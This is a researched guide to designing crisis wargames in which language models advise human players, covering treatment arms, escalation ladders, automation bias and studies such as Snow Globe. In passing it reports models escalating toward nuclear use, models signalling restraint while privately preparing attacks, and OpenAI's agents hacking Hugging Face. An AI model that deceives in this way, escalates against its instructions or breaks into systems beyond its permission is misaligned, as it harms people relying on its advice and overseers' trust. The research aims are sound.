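# Designing crisis wargames in which language models advise human decision-makers

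## What a crisis wargame with an AI adviser consists of

A crisis wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions for opposing sides in a simulated confrontation that could become a war, and face the consequences. The players act as presidents, ministers, commanders and their staffs. Two Prussian officers, a father and son named von Reiswitz, wrote the first modern wargame rules in the 1820s, for battles. In the 1950s the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, built games about the politics of the Cold War. Wargames are one of the few ways to learn about nuclear crises because, as *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out, history offers no nuclear war between states to observe.

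Some crisis wargames now include an AI adviser, a language model that gives information or recommendations while a human makes the decisions. The organisers of these games want to know how the advice changes what people decide.

### The parts of the game

The scenario describes where and when the crisis happens, how the two sides got there, and what each controls when play begins. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, a guide for newcomers, advises designers to assume that players will not read a thick briefing packet. Maps, mock newscasts and role-players work better.

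Players sit in teams, usually one per side and often in separate rooms. Each team has goals, such as avoiding war with a named country. A control team runs the clock and enforces the rules. Facilitators help players with procedure but must not warn them, even when they see a mistake coming.

A crisis wargame is played in moves, also called turns, each of which is one round of decisions. The decision window is the real time players have to complete a move. Game time is the time that passes in the simulated world, and a single move may cover an hour of it or several months. Game time has to pass for players to see the results of their orders. If the game has to fit into one afternoon, adding moves leaves players less time to consider each one.

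During a move, the organisers may introduce an inject, which is new information or a new event, such as a leaked cable or a sunken ship. Injects give the organisers closer control over the pressure on the players than a live opponent would, but they can also spoil a game. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) warns against scripting so many events in advance that the players' decisions no longer determine what happens.

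Adjudication means deciding what happens in the game world as a result of the players' moves. Experts may use their judgement, which the British handbook calls free adjudication. Under rigid adjudication, fixed rules and tables determine the outcome, and in semi-rigid games the experts may overrule the tables. In some games, the players agree on what would probably happen.

The game ends with a debrief, which military organisers call a hot wash or an after action review. Much of the evidence comes from it. Panda and Reddie argue that the value of a game, particularly one played only once or twice, lies in how and why the players decided as well as in what they chose. The debrief matters more when there is an AI adviser, because software can log every question and answer but not whether anyone believed the answers.

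### One move, from briefing to consequences

In one invented game, two states, Merrow and Kest, lie on either side of a narrow strait. Kest's coastguard has boarded a Merrowan cable-repair ship and is holding its crew of 31. Merrow's team consists of a president, a foreign minister and a defence minister, with the AI adviser on a laptop between them. They want to get the crew back and avoid war. The third move opens with a two-minute mock news bulletin. The team has forty minutes to decide, and the move covers twelve hours of game time.

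Ten minutes in, the defence minister types a summary of the situation and asks for options. The model returns three: protest through a neutral state, send a frigate to shadow the captured ship, or seize a Kestan vessel in return. It recommends the frigate. The foreign minister dislikes this because a warship would make it harder for Kest to release the crew quietly. At minute 22 a facilitator hands over an inject, an unconfirmed report that one of the crew has died. Nobody consults the model again. The president orders the frigate to sail but stay outside Kest's territorial waters, and adds a private message through the neutral state. She writes both orders on a form, with a sentence giving her reasons.

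In the other room, Kest's team, which cannot see those orders, has sent the captured ship into port and put its coastal missile batteries on alert. The adjudicators, two officers and a retired diplomat, compare the forms and judge that the ship reaches port before the frigate arrives. They estimate a one-in-three chance that a nervous battery crew points its targeting radar at the frigate, so they roll a die, and the radar comes on. The fourth move opens with the captured ship's crew ashore in Kest, a Merrowan warship under a missile battery's radar, and the private message still unanswered. Both teams have fewer options than they had an hour ago, although neither ordered an attack.

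At the debrief, the player acting as president explains that she had settled on the frigate before anyone consulted the AI adviser. She says the advice mattered only because it made the foreign minister easier to overrule. This is a problem for anyone studying reliance, which is how far a player's decision moves towards the advice received. Her order matches the recommendation almost perfectly, but by her account the advice did not change her decision.

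### The escalation ladder

To compare one game with another, researchers need some way to say how far a crisis has gone. Many use an escalation ladder, a list of possible actions ordered from conciliation to all-out war, in which each step is a rung. The best-known example comes from the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who published a ladder of 44 rungs in 1965. A short one for the strait might look like this:

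| Rung | Example in the invented game |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offer talks or a concession |
| 2 | Protest in public or impose sanctions |
| 3 | Move forces into view or raise their alert |
| 4 | Seize a vessel or block a port |
| 5 | Fire on a single military target |
| 6 | Fight openly with conventional forces |
| 7 | Use nuclear weapons |

Merrow's frigate and Kest's missile batteries both belong on rung 3. The president's private message belongs on rung 1, but she sent it in the same move, so the analyst has to decide whether to score the highest rung, the average or each order separately. An "average rung of 3.4" is a doubtful measure because the numbers only rank the rungs, and the step from 6 to 7 is not the same size as the step from 1 to 2. The radar incident also raised the danger, though no player chose to escalate.

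In some games, players choose from a fixed menu of moves, so the designer can assign each option a rung on the escalation ladder before play begins. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) mentions two automated games with menus, one with 7 types of move and the other with 27. In an open-ended game, players write whatever orders they like, and somebody has to place each order on the ladder afterwards.

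### Games that teach, explore or repeat

A teaching game succeeds if its players come away better prepared. The Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, has one called HyDRA, which students on its general staff course designed in 2022. In the game, players deal with a hybrid attack on a military agency.

An exploratory game is meant to inform whoever asked the question, and it suits problems that nobody yet understands well. In Assent, a game that NATO Allied Command Transformation has presented, players represent fictional countries in a fictionalised NATO and have to reach consensus during a crisis. One playing of such a game can show that something is plausible, but not how probable it is. The British handbook gives the example of a game at the Russian naval academy in 1902–03, in which two captains played out a future war with Japan. They argued in their report that the best way to defeat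 Russia's Far Eastern squadrons was a surprise attack without a declaration of war, which is how Japan opened the real war at Port Arthur in February 1904. The admiral who umpired the game appears to have ignored the report.

Organisers also repeat some games as experiments. Many groups play the same scenario while the organisers vary one condition, such as whether the team has an AI adviser. The games that share one version of that condition form a treatment arm. Military handbooks express caution about this use. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists "not reproducible" among the limitations of wargames and says meaningful numbers would take considerable time and resources. Two groups with identical briefings will indeed diverge simply because they contain different people. This is why organisers repeat the game, since with only one advised group and one unadvised group, nobody can separate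 the effect of the advice from the effect of the personalities.

Measuring how advice affects decisions requires this last kind of game. A one-off game can still help earlier by showing what players ask an adviser. Using one game for every purpose is less promising. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College recommended in 1966 that designers choose either experience for the players or information for decision-makers as the main purpose. The two purposes conflict when a player accepts a bad recommendation from an AI adviser, because a teacher will want to stop play and an experimenter needs to let it continue.

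### The language model and its three roles

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developers train it to do this on an enormous body of writing, and then usually train it further towards answers that people rate as helpful. Given a prompt, which contains the user's question and any background, the model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The software picks one at random, favouring the more probable fragments, adds it to the text and repeats the process. An early pick can affect everything after it, so if "escort" and "blockade" are almost equally likely at some point in a sentence, the same prompt can lead to two quite different plans. Organisers can reduce the randomness, but they will then see only a narrow part of what the model might have advised.

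Hogan and Brennen used Snow Globe, their open-source system for playing text-based wargames, to simulate a dispute over a province between the invented countries Azuristan and Crimsonia, with a model playing each leader. When the prompts told both leaders to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in 1 run out of 20. It broke out in 4 out of 20 with one such leader and one hawk, and in 14 out of 20 with two hawks. Hogan and Brennen caution against taking the raw frequencies too seriously. Still, anyone who ran the version with two peaceable leaders only once might have got the one run in which armed conflict broke out.

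Those were model runs, meaning games or stretches of games in which language models make the decisions without human players. The model is a player in these runs, and the result applies to that model under those instructions. It is weak evidence of how human leaders would behave, as Panda and Reddie insist, and the exercise would not count as a wargame under the NATO handbook. Model runs are still relevant to choosing an adviser, since a model that readily escalates as a player may also recommend escalation. If people play against a model, the result applies to people facing that particular opponent, which may not act as a human adversary would.

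When the same model acts as an adviser, the game's result is about the people it advises. Snow Globe supports this arrangement, with a human leader and a staff of models that each offer a view. Such a game can show how these players decided when given this advice in this form. It doesn't measure the quality of the model, because players may leave excellent advice unread or be persuaded by poor advice that arrives at the right moment.

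An adjudicating model shapes the events that everyone else responds to. Snow Globe's adjudicator receives the players' plans and an instruction to combine them into a story of what happens next. Adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" is enough to introduce events that no player ordered. Hogan and Brennen report that one of the adjudicator's most common faults is departing from the players' stated plans, usually by inventing new ones. If the adjudicator in the strait game had invented a Kestan missile launch, Merrow's next order might have been aggressive, and that aggression would have reflected the adjudicator's error at least as much as Merrow's players or their adviser.

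Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025), of the US Naval War College, observe in *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* that people can question a human adjudicator's reasoning but often accept a computer model's ruling without argument. They call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. An adviser can provoke the same tendency, so if machines both advise and adjudicate, it may be hard to tell which role caused it. Using one model for both is worse, because the assumptions behind the advice would then also determine whether the advice works.

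### What armed forces already use

Language models have become ordinary office tools in the US military. On 31 August 2026, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT was approved for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

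Other tools support commanders more directly. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes Agent Network, launched in June 2026, which scans intelligence and operational systems and uses what it finds to give commanders options within seconds, while humans still select the targets. The article also describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system, not necessarily a language model, drew up courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their courses of action were viable. The vendor had cleaned and organised the data beforehand, which would not happen in a real crisis.

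The US Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions when they lose contact with their commanders, according to *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (Report, 2026), a Russian-language news account of a review by the US Government Accountability Office. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical staff prototyped dozens of apps, including AI bots, alongside operators at US Transportation Command during the Iran war.

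These accounts all describe staffs and units in the United States. They do not show whether a president or cabinet has consulted a language model while deciding how to respond in a crisis, what they asked it, or how much weight they gave the answer. Other governments may well be using language models in ways that these American reports would not capture. Game designers therefore have no documented arrangement at the top of government to copy. For now, they have to guess whether a president would receive the model's advice directly or through an aide who summarises it, and defend that choice.

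## Choosing the question and the comparison groups

A project on "AI in crisis decision-making" could study the adviser, the people it advises, or whether those people notice its mistakes. Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), by Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND, repeats an old rule among game designers that they can game a lot of things but have to be specific about the question. The rule matters here because each question needs a different game. Organisers can find out what a model recommends without human players. To learn whether its advice changes decisions, they need some teams that get the advice and some that don't. To learn whether people catch bad advice, they have to give some teams deliberately wrong advice.

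### What does the model recommend?

In the cheapest design, the organisers describe a crisis to a model, ask it for advice and record the answer. The treatment arms are different models or different versions of the prompt, and the organisers can run each one hundreds of times because they don't need to recruit participants.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) compares models' advice across prompts that differ only in language. Two fictional states, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium. In each round, both choose a level of pressure from 0 (doing nothing) to 10 (a nuclear launch). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. The researchers scripted nine rounds of worsening crisis, then had each of nine models act as Alpha's strategic adviser and choose a level for the tenth. Because the first nine rounds were scripted, earlier play cannot explain a difference in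 the tenth. The design is better for comparing languages than for estimating how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike, because a launch destroys Beta and wins Alpha the game.

A single answer isn't enough to establish what a model recommends, because the same model may answer differently if the options come in another order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) therefore repeats each run, shuffles the order of the answers and adds framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Conditions inside the game can also matter a great deal. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play nuclear crises against each other on an escalation ladder that ran up to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. One of them, GPT-5.2, had a median peak of 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline, so it would have seemed fairly restrained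 if tested only in open-ended games.

Adding a human group to this design shows how the model's advice differs from what a staff would have produced. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about a Taiwan Strait crisis with two versions of the US National Security Council, one human and one AI. On every turn, the AI council produced a long list of recommendations covering nearly every angle, including evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and public messaging. The human council chose the issues it thought most pressing and made a few large decisions. A single exercise can't establish how general this difference is, but the difference makes it hard to compare AI and human advice on equal terms.

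### Does its advice change what people decide?

A model's recommendations do not show whether anyone would follow them. To find out, organisers need to run a game many times, with rules simple enough to make that possible. Rautenbach (2025) calls this experimental wargaming in *Play to prevent*.

The obvious comparison is between teams with the adviser and teams without it. Suppose that in the strait game Merrow's advised teams send the frigate more often. The recommendation may have contained an idea that the team would otherwise have missed, or players may have deferred to it because a machine produced it. Using the laptop may also have changed the discussion regardless of the advice, because typing the question and reading out the answer took minutes that the team would otherwise have spent arguing about Kest. A ministry deciding whether to install such a system may not care which of these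 happened, because it wants to know the total effect. A researcher who wants to know whether advice has more influence when it comes from an AI needs another arm, in which human staff give the same advice.

To test whether players treat AI advice differently from human advice, both groups must receive the same advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) did this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The description of the adviser was identical except that it referred to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. A game designer can do something similar by having the model write its advice before play begins, then presenting the text to some teams as AI output and to others as the work of their staff. If the options,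 their order and the time of arrival are all the same, any systematic difference between the groups comes from what the players believe about who wrote the advice.

Horowitz and Kahn also varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been tested. When the description mentioned extensive testing and training, people changed their answers most often for the human analyst. When it said the adviser was still undergoing testing, they changed them more often for the AI. A sentence in the introduction therefore changed which adviser had more influence. If organisers present the AI adviser as the latest technology and the human staff without comment, they will be comparing the advisers' reputations.

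Giving both advisers the same content makes the game less realistic. A human staff would be unlikely to hand the president a list covering every angle, as the AI council in the Taiwan game did. A live model also answers follow-up questions, and a scripted officer can't match all of its answers. Designers can script both advisers and give up the conversation, or they can let the human staff work in its own way. Scripting is better for explaining why advice has an effect, while the natural version is better for deciding whether a model should take over some of a staff's work. However, the natural version can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of what each adviser chose to say.

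Teams assigned to play without AI may still consult a language model on their phones without the organisers knowing. A team that does so is no longer a valid comparison. Organisers can collect phones, or at least ask about AI use in the debrief.

The designers also have to decide who plays Kest, Merrow's opponent. Worman and Rooney warn that when AI replaces the actors in a game, its organisers may learn more about human-machine interaction than about the problem they set out to study. This game is meant to study human-machine interaction, but only between Merrow's players and their adviser. If a model also plays Kest, Merrow's team will be reacting to two machines. It is safer to have people play Kest or to script its moves.

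### Do people catch its bad advice?

When the advice is good, a team that judges it carefully looks the same as a team that accepts anything. Organisers therefore need a comparison group that receives wrong advice, in the same format and the same confident tone as the good advice.

Players must be able to find the flaw. In the strait game, the adviser might give the range of Kest's coastal missiles as 20 kilometres, when the map on the wall shows 60, and recommend holding the frigate at 30. Players can catch this mistake by checking the map. A recommendation to seize a Kestan vessel would be a worse test. It is aggressive, but a sensible minister could agree with it after careful thought, so a team that accepted it would not necessarily have missed anything.

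With sound and flawed advice, human staff and play without AI, the main comparisons are these:

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Sound AI advice and play without AI | The total effect of having the adviser, including the time it takes up |
| Human staff advice and play without AI | The effect of getting this advice from people |
| Sound AI advice and human staff advice of equal content | The effect of believing that a machine wrote it |
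| Flawed AI advice and sound AI advice | Whether players respond to the quality of the advice |
| Flawed AI advice and play without AI | Whether the error leads teams to choices they would not have made alone |
| Flawed AI advice and the same flaw from human staff | Whether errors get past people more easily when they come from a machine |

Researchers often skip the last of these because it requires another group of teams. Without it, though, they can't tell whether a team missed the missile error because of automation bias or because it would trust any kind of adviser.

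*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a worked example of most of these comparisons. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Eight conditions varied whether the advice came from a human or an AI, whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right or wrong. A ninth condition had no advice. Of all the trials counted, including those where the AI was right, the cadets followed incorrect AI advice in 3.9 percent and the public in 9.0 percent. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the participants, they estimated 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

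Both groups also failed to act on correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have distrusted the AI and others may have felt sure of their first answer. The sound arm is needed because an experiment with only flawed advice would have missed these failures and made the cadets look like excellent users of AI. The comparison between cadets and public is weaker than the comparisons within each group, since people were not randomly assigned to West Point and the public took the survey three years earlier.

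Participants in the no-advice condition gave one answer and couldn't revise it, so the researchers couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. In a crisis game, unadvised teams should get the same opportunity to reconsider as advised teams, at the same point in the move. A designer interested in omission could also have the adviser leave something out. For example, the second page of the intelligence summary could mention that Kest has put its batteries on alert, and the adviser's overview could omit it. If unadvised teams act on the alert more often than advised ones, the overview has probably made people read less carefully.

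It is hard to say how far the West Point figures apply to a crisis team. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft, and in the easier rounds they could check the answer against the shape of its wings and tail. A team in a wargame has much longer to look for mistakes, but it can't check most of its decisions against a known correct answer.

### The US-China game by Lamparth and colleagues

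Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, ran a game with well-chosen treatment arms that is easy to mistake for a study of AI advice. The players were 214 people with backgrounds in government, the military, intelligence or academia, in 48 teams. (The conference version that Lamparth and colleagues published in October 2024 counts 107 experts; the larger figure comes from a later version.)

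The game takes place in 2026. China's maritime militia has surrounded an American carrier strike group near the Taiwan Strait with small vessels and fired light weapons at a US helicopter. The players are deputy cabinet officials and commanders who advise the president. He has given them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis with China. The strike group has a new AI system that links the ships' defences. It can choose targets and fire by itself, or leave the decision to fire to a human.

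In the first move, teams recommended rules for opening fire, including how much to leave to the AI. Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied two details in the briefing: how often the system had assessed threats correctly in testing (70–85 percent or 95–99 percent of the time) and how much training the crew had on it (basic or thorough).

By the second move, the president had switched the system on regardless of what the team recommended, and a US destroyer had fired on militia vessels and killed Chinese fishermen. The third random variation was China's posture. Some teams learned that Beijing was claiming control of the seas and airspace around Taiwan. Others learned that it had condemned the attack but called for calm and pulled its vessels back from the strike group. The teams then chose their responses from a list that ran from diplomacy to invasion.

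Three conditions with two versions each make eight combinations, so if the organisers spread the 48 teams evenly, each combination gets six. Each comparison can still use all 48 teams, because half of them get one version of a condition and half get the other, whatever else is in their briefing. Testing the conditions together takes far fewer teams than running a separate experiment of the same size for each.

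Lamparth and colleagues found that China's posture affected the human teams' choices, but they found no effect from the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training. With 48 teams they could have missed a modest effect, but it is still surprising that teams responded in much the same way to a weapon that misjudges as many as 30 percent of threats as to one that misjudges at most 5 percent.

The designers wrote the events of the second move in advance, so choices in the first move had no influence on them. Every team therefore faced the same second crisis, and earlier decisions could not confound the comparison between the two Chinese postures. The drawback is that a team that recommended holding fire no matter what still found out three days later that the ships had fired.

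The AI in the scenario was a weapon, and the only advisers were the human players, so these results don't measure the effect of advice from a language model. The accuracy result is about whether officials will hand control of a weapon to a machine. It is not evidence that people ignore how reliable their AI adviser is. A study of advice could use the same scenario but give some teams a model that recommends rules for opening fire and give other teams no model. The two accuracy figures would then describe the model instead of the weapon.

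*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, needs to be read with the same care because its games also concerned AI but did not study advice from it. CSIS ran the games in early 2023 as a randomised trial with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. The organisers varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI.

### The simulated teams

Lamparth and colleagues then had language models play the same game in separate runs. For each game, one model received the briefing and the backgrounds of six invented players, wrote out their discussion and filled in the team's form. They ran 80 such games for each version of the set-up. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now outdated, so the results describe what OpenAI's models did in 2023 and 2024.

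The game offered 21 possible actions over its two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so overall agreement was around half. GPT-3.5, the oldest model, was closest to the human teams by this count. But the count gives firing on a ship the same weight as gathering intelligence, and GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often than the other two models. It fired more often when the briefing included the president's priorities than when Lamparth and colleagues removed them, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation.

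The simulated players' discussions were shallow. Each player typically spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the others, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Telling the models that the players had to argue their way to an agreement did not help. Lamparth and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference between the choices of teams described as all strict pacifists and teams described as all aggressive sociopaths. This is a serious failure for a simulation of people, because organisers choose particular players expecting that who they are will matter. The discussions improved from GPT-3.5 to the later models, and Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to do better still.

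The prompt for the simulated games told the models to imitate a team of humans as accurately as possible, so the games don't show what the models themselves would have advised. A model could predict that American officials would hold fire but suggest something else if asked for its own recommendation.

### Whose decisions the game is about

Wargaming experts disagree about what a game that includes models can study. Panda and Reddie see a wargame as a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions, and they call it a category error to treat a game between models as one. They think people make this error when they see a wargame as a search for the best move. They accept that games between models produce data about models, so their position allows researchers to ask what a model recommends, as long as nobody presents the answer as a forecast of how a human crisis would go. Whether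 advice changes decisions and whether people catch its errors are questions about human judgement, so on this view studying them requires human players. Panda and Reddie would welcome models as assistants in such games, for instance to help players think through an adversary's likely responses, with the human decision-maker still "the unit of analysis".

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, agree that games between models reveal much more about models than about people. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and they expect human-AI teams to make more and more strategic decisions. They object to defining wargames by their human players, and would have wargames study the cognition of decision-makers, human or not. Under that definition, a wargame can properly study the model's recommendations. Their approach is also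 relevant to whether advice changes decisions, because they want to study how the human-AI team takes up the AI's answers.

If the president and her adviser count as one decision-maker, as in League and Dawson's wider definition, the main result is the difference between teams with the AI and teams without it. If the study is about the president alone, the designer also needs the human-staff arm to explain why her decisions changed. The narrower focus seems more useful for most studies of advice, because a government that knows only that the combined team did worse won't know whether to change the model or retrain the people. This is a reason to choose the narrower question, but it doesn't make League and Dawson's definition wrong.

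They also point out that running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely but leaves its biases intact. The same problem arises in games with human players, because fifty teams with the same AI adviser have different people but receive advice with the same biases. To draw conclusions about AI advice in general, the organisers would have to assign different models to different treatment arms.

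In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) doubts that language models will ever play a matrix wargame as an expert would. In these games, players argue in words for what their actions should achieve. She says human players arrive with grudges and favourites and forget things, whereas a model has no grudge against the facilitator and draws on more information than any real official could. She makes an exception for anyone who expects models to replace humans in strategic decisions.

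The results for simulated pacifists and sociopaths support her view, at least for models of that period. Her word "ever" makes a much broader claim that also covers future models, and some of her evidence for it is thin. She cites the recent hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as a reason to doubt that a model could be as levelheaded as a wargame requires, but a break-in by autonomous agents is weak evidence of how a model would play a foreign minister.

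Her doubts apply to the human side of the experiment. Organisers who are short of players might want to use simulated teams as the group without an adviser and compare them with real teams that have one. If models don't behave like people, any difference between the groups could come from the simulation rather than the advice. Her argument doesn't rule out using a model to advise human players, since an adviser doesn't have to behave like a person.

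## Where to place the human players

A crisis decision involves describing the problem, listing what the government could do about it, and choosing. In the strait game, the defence minister described the problem, the model listed three options, and the president chose one and changed it. Organisers could give the model much more or much less of this work and still say that the players had an AI adviser, so they need to decide which of these jobs the people in their game will do.

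Most designs put the human players in one of five positions. A veto here means the power to stop an order from taking effect.

| Position | Who frames the problem | Who generates options | Who can veto | What it measures | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each player has a personal AI adviser | The player, by what they ask | Players and model | The human team | When people consult a model and what they take from it | The effect on people who would not have asked |
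| A human leader has an AI staff | The models, in their summaries | The models, unless the leader adds some | The leader | How a leader chooses between machine opinions | The disputes and experience of a human staff |
| A human approves or rejects a finished AI recommendation | The model | The model | The human | Acceptance, including acceptance of errors | What the human would have proposed |
| A human side faces an AI opponent | Each side, for itself | Each side, for itself | The humans, over their own orders | How people respond to this opponent | How they would respond to a human adversary |
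| A human takes over one role in a model run | The models, through earlier moves | The human, for that role | The human, over that role | How a person's choice differs from a model's | Whether people would have got into this crisis |

Personal advisers leave players the most freedom, which makes the results harder to interpret. The players who ask for the most advice may be those least sure what to do, so a link between heavy use and poor decisions wouldn't show that the advice was bad. Also, if everyone on a team consults the same model, three ministers may come to the table with the same idea and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

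An AI staff can mislead its leader in the same way. Organisers can give each staff member a persona, a written character and outlook, but one model may write all the answers. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study in which language models bargained over the sovereignty of Greenland, warns that an advisory system made up only of GPT models would reflect a single geopolitical outlook. It suggests using several models with different outlooks.

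An AI opponent saves the organisers from recruiting a second team, but players may learn the wrong lessons from it. The models in *AI Arms and Influence* chose a public signal and a private action on every turn, and the two didn't have to match, so a model could signal restraint while preparing to attack. People who played against such a model might learn to recognise its bluffs and then find the skill useless against a real government. An AI opponent makes more sense when the organisers want to study how people treat an opponent they know to be a machine.

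The idea of letting a person take over a role that a machine could play is at least forty years old. Bennett and Davis (1984), in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis*, describe a RAND system for games of conventional and nuclear strategy in which software could play any or all of the sides. They found it hard to work out how to combine people and machines effectively. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) offer more recent guidance in *Carbon and Silicon, Coexist or Compete?*, a survey of how people interact with simulations made up of AI agents, but the users they consider are researchers conducting studies, whose job differs from a crisis player's.

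The person who takes over needs the same information and choices as the model for the comparison to be fair. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* proposes, as a next step, that people play the Greenland game with the same eight possible actions and role instructions as the models. The person would still inherit a crisis that models had created, and how far it had gone would depend on the entry point, the move at which people take over.

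### How people and models share a game in Snow Globe

In Snow Globe, the system by Hogan and Brennen, a program called the control runs the game and keeps its history, an ordered list of events so far. On each move, the control sends every player the history, a description of that player's persona and a question, normally "What action or actions do you take in response?" A language model usually answers, but organisers can give any of these roles to a person, who sees the same prompt on a web page and types a reply. The rest of the system treats that reply as it would a model's.

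In Snow Globe, the software collects an answer from each member of a team and passes the answers to the team's leader, who combines them into one response. A person who leads a team of models therefore has an AI staff. A person can also play one country against a model playing the other. Organisers can keep a separate history for each side so that neither sees everything the other knows. A person can also take over as control, the game's moderator.

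A person and a model receive the same prompt, so their answers are easier to compare. But a player who works only through a web page can't interrupt colleagues or notice when they look doubtful. Snow Globe also handles only text, which rules out games that depend on exact positions on a complicated map. In the strait game, players could no longer check the adviser's missile range against the map on the wall.

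People also slow the game down. Hogan and Brennen had one model play a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in place of a human group. The model finished in less than a minute, whereas a small group of people might take twenty minutes or more. If even one person joins a game between models, the game can go only as fast as that person plays.

### The CIA and In-Q-Tel game

The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a non-profit firm that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, used Snow Globe to test personal AI advisers. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game from April 2025 in which six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis, with help from one another and from their AI advisers. The countries in the scenario had invented names, and the model was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

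Before play, the participants chose their advisers from six personas. The Pacifist favoured the least aggressive course of action and the Aggressor the most aggressive. The Tactician concentrated on immediate problems and the Strategist on long-term outcomes. The Detail Oriented persona produced specific plans, and the Big Picture persona emphasised goals and priorities. The personas affected the answers even when players did not ask for a particular slant. When one player asked the Tactician about Ukraine, it covered both the short and the long term but directed the player's attention to Ukraine's immediate role.

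Letting players choose their advisers makes it hard to measure the advisers' influence. If players with the Aggressor had ordered more attacks, they might have been following its advice, or they might have picked it because they already favoured force. An experiment would need to assign the personas at random.

The participants used their advisers in six ways:

- to get oriented in the scenario
- to look up facts
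- to ask for explanations of concepts, people and events
- to compare courses of action
- to organise information and put it in sequence
- to write and improve recommendations and other text

Much of what an adviser does happens before or after players make a choice, so researchers who look only at whether players followed a recommendation will miss it. Skill also mattered. One participant had much more experience writing prompts than the others and was the only one who asked the adviser for its sources and reasoning.

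In the survey afterwards, participants rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. All respondents agreed that their adviser "seemed accurate". Three-quarters said it helped them or their team achieve their goals, and three-quarters said it suggested a course of action they had not considered. Half agreed that it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral. These figures can't come from all six players, because three-quarters of six is not a whole number. They would all fit four respondents, so two players probably didn't answer. It is also unclear what "accurate" meant in a crisis between invented countries. The model made up plausible details about the countries, which Brennan and colleagues consider an advantage in a wargame, but players had no outside source to check those details against.

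The most useful lessons for other designers are about what players expect from an AI tool. In an earlier play-test, the organisers used Mistral 7B, a small model that can run on local hardware. Several participants treated it like a search engine and asked about current events. When it failed, some became frustrated and thought less of the whole game. Brennan and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT had shaped their expectations. For the April game, they switched to the larger model and wrote a user guide with sample prompts.

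They had also tried to personalise the play-test advisers by asking participants beforehand what they wanted, but the resulting personas behaved much alike. They suspected that people cannot say what they want from such a tool until they have seen what it can do. In other tests, Mistral 7B often favoured negotiation even when that contradicted its persona. An organiser who assigns an Aggressor to one treatment arm should first check that it behaves aggressively.

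Long answers were another problem. Some ran to more than 1,000 words, which take about four minutes to read, when players may have only forty minutes to make a decision. The survey did not ask about length, but Brennan and colleagues concluded from the players' behaviour that long answers sometimes overwhelmed or discouraged people even when the content was valuable. They recommend sample prompts that produce shorter answers.

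Brennan and colleagues call their findings preliminary, but also say the findings confirm AI's potential to improve intelligence officers' work. The satisfaction of a handful of players is not enough evidence for that claim. The game had no comparison group without advisers, and the organisers measured satisfaction and use, not the quality of decisions.

### Two councils in a Taiwan crisis

In its Taiwan game of December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University had people and a model do the same job separately. Nine people, most of them with government experience, played the deputies who prepare decisions for the US National Security Council. GPT-4 played the same nine deputies and was given only their job titles. A human team playing China responded separately to each group's decisions over three turns.

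The crisis began when a US destroyer broke down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels harassed it. The human council authorised lethal force if necessary to reach the ship. It later ordered a cyber operation against Chinese jamming and warned that it would treat an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. The AI council mostly stuck to defensive measures, diplomacy and limited sanctions.

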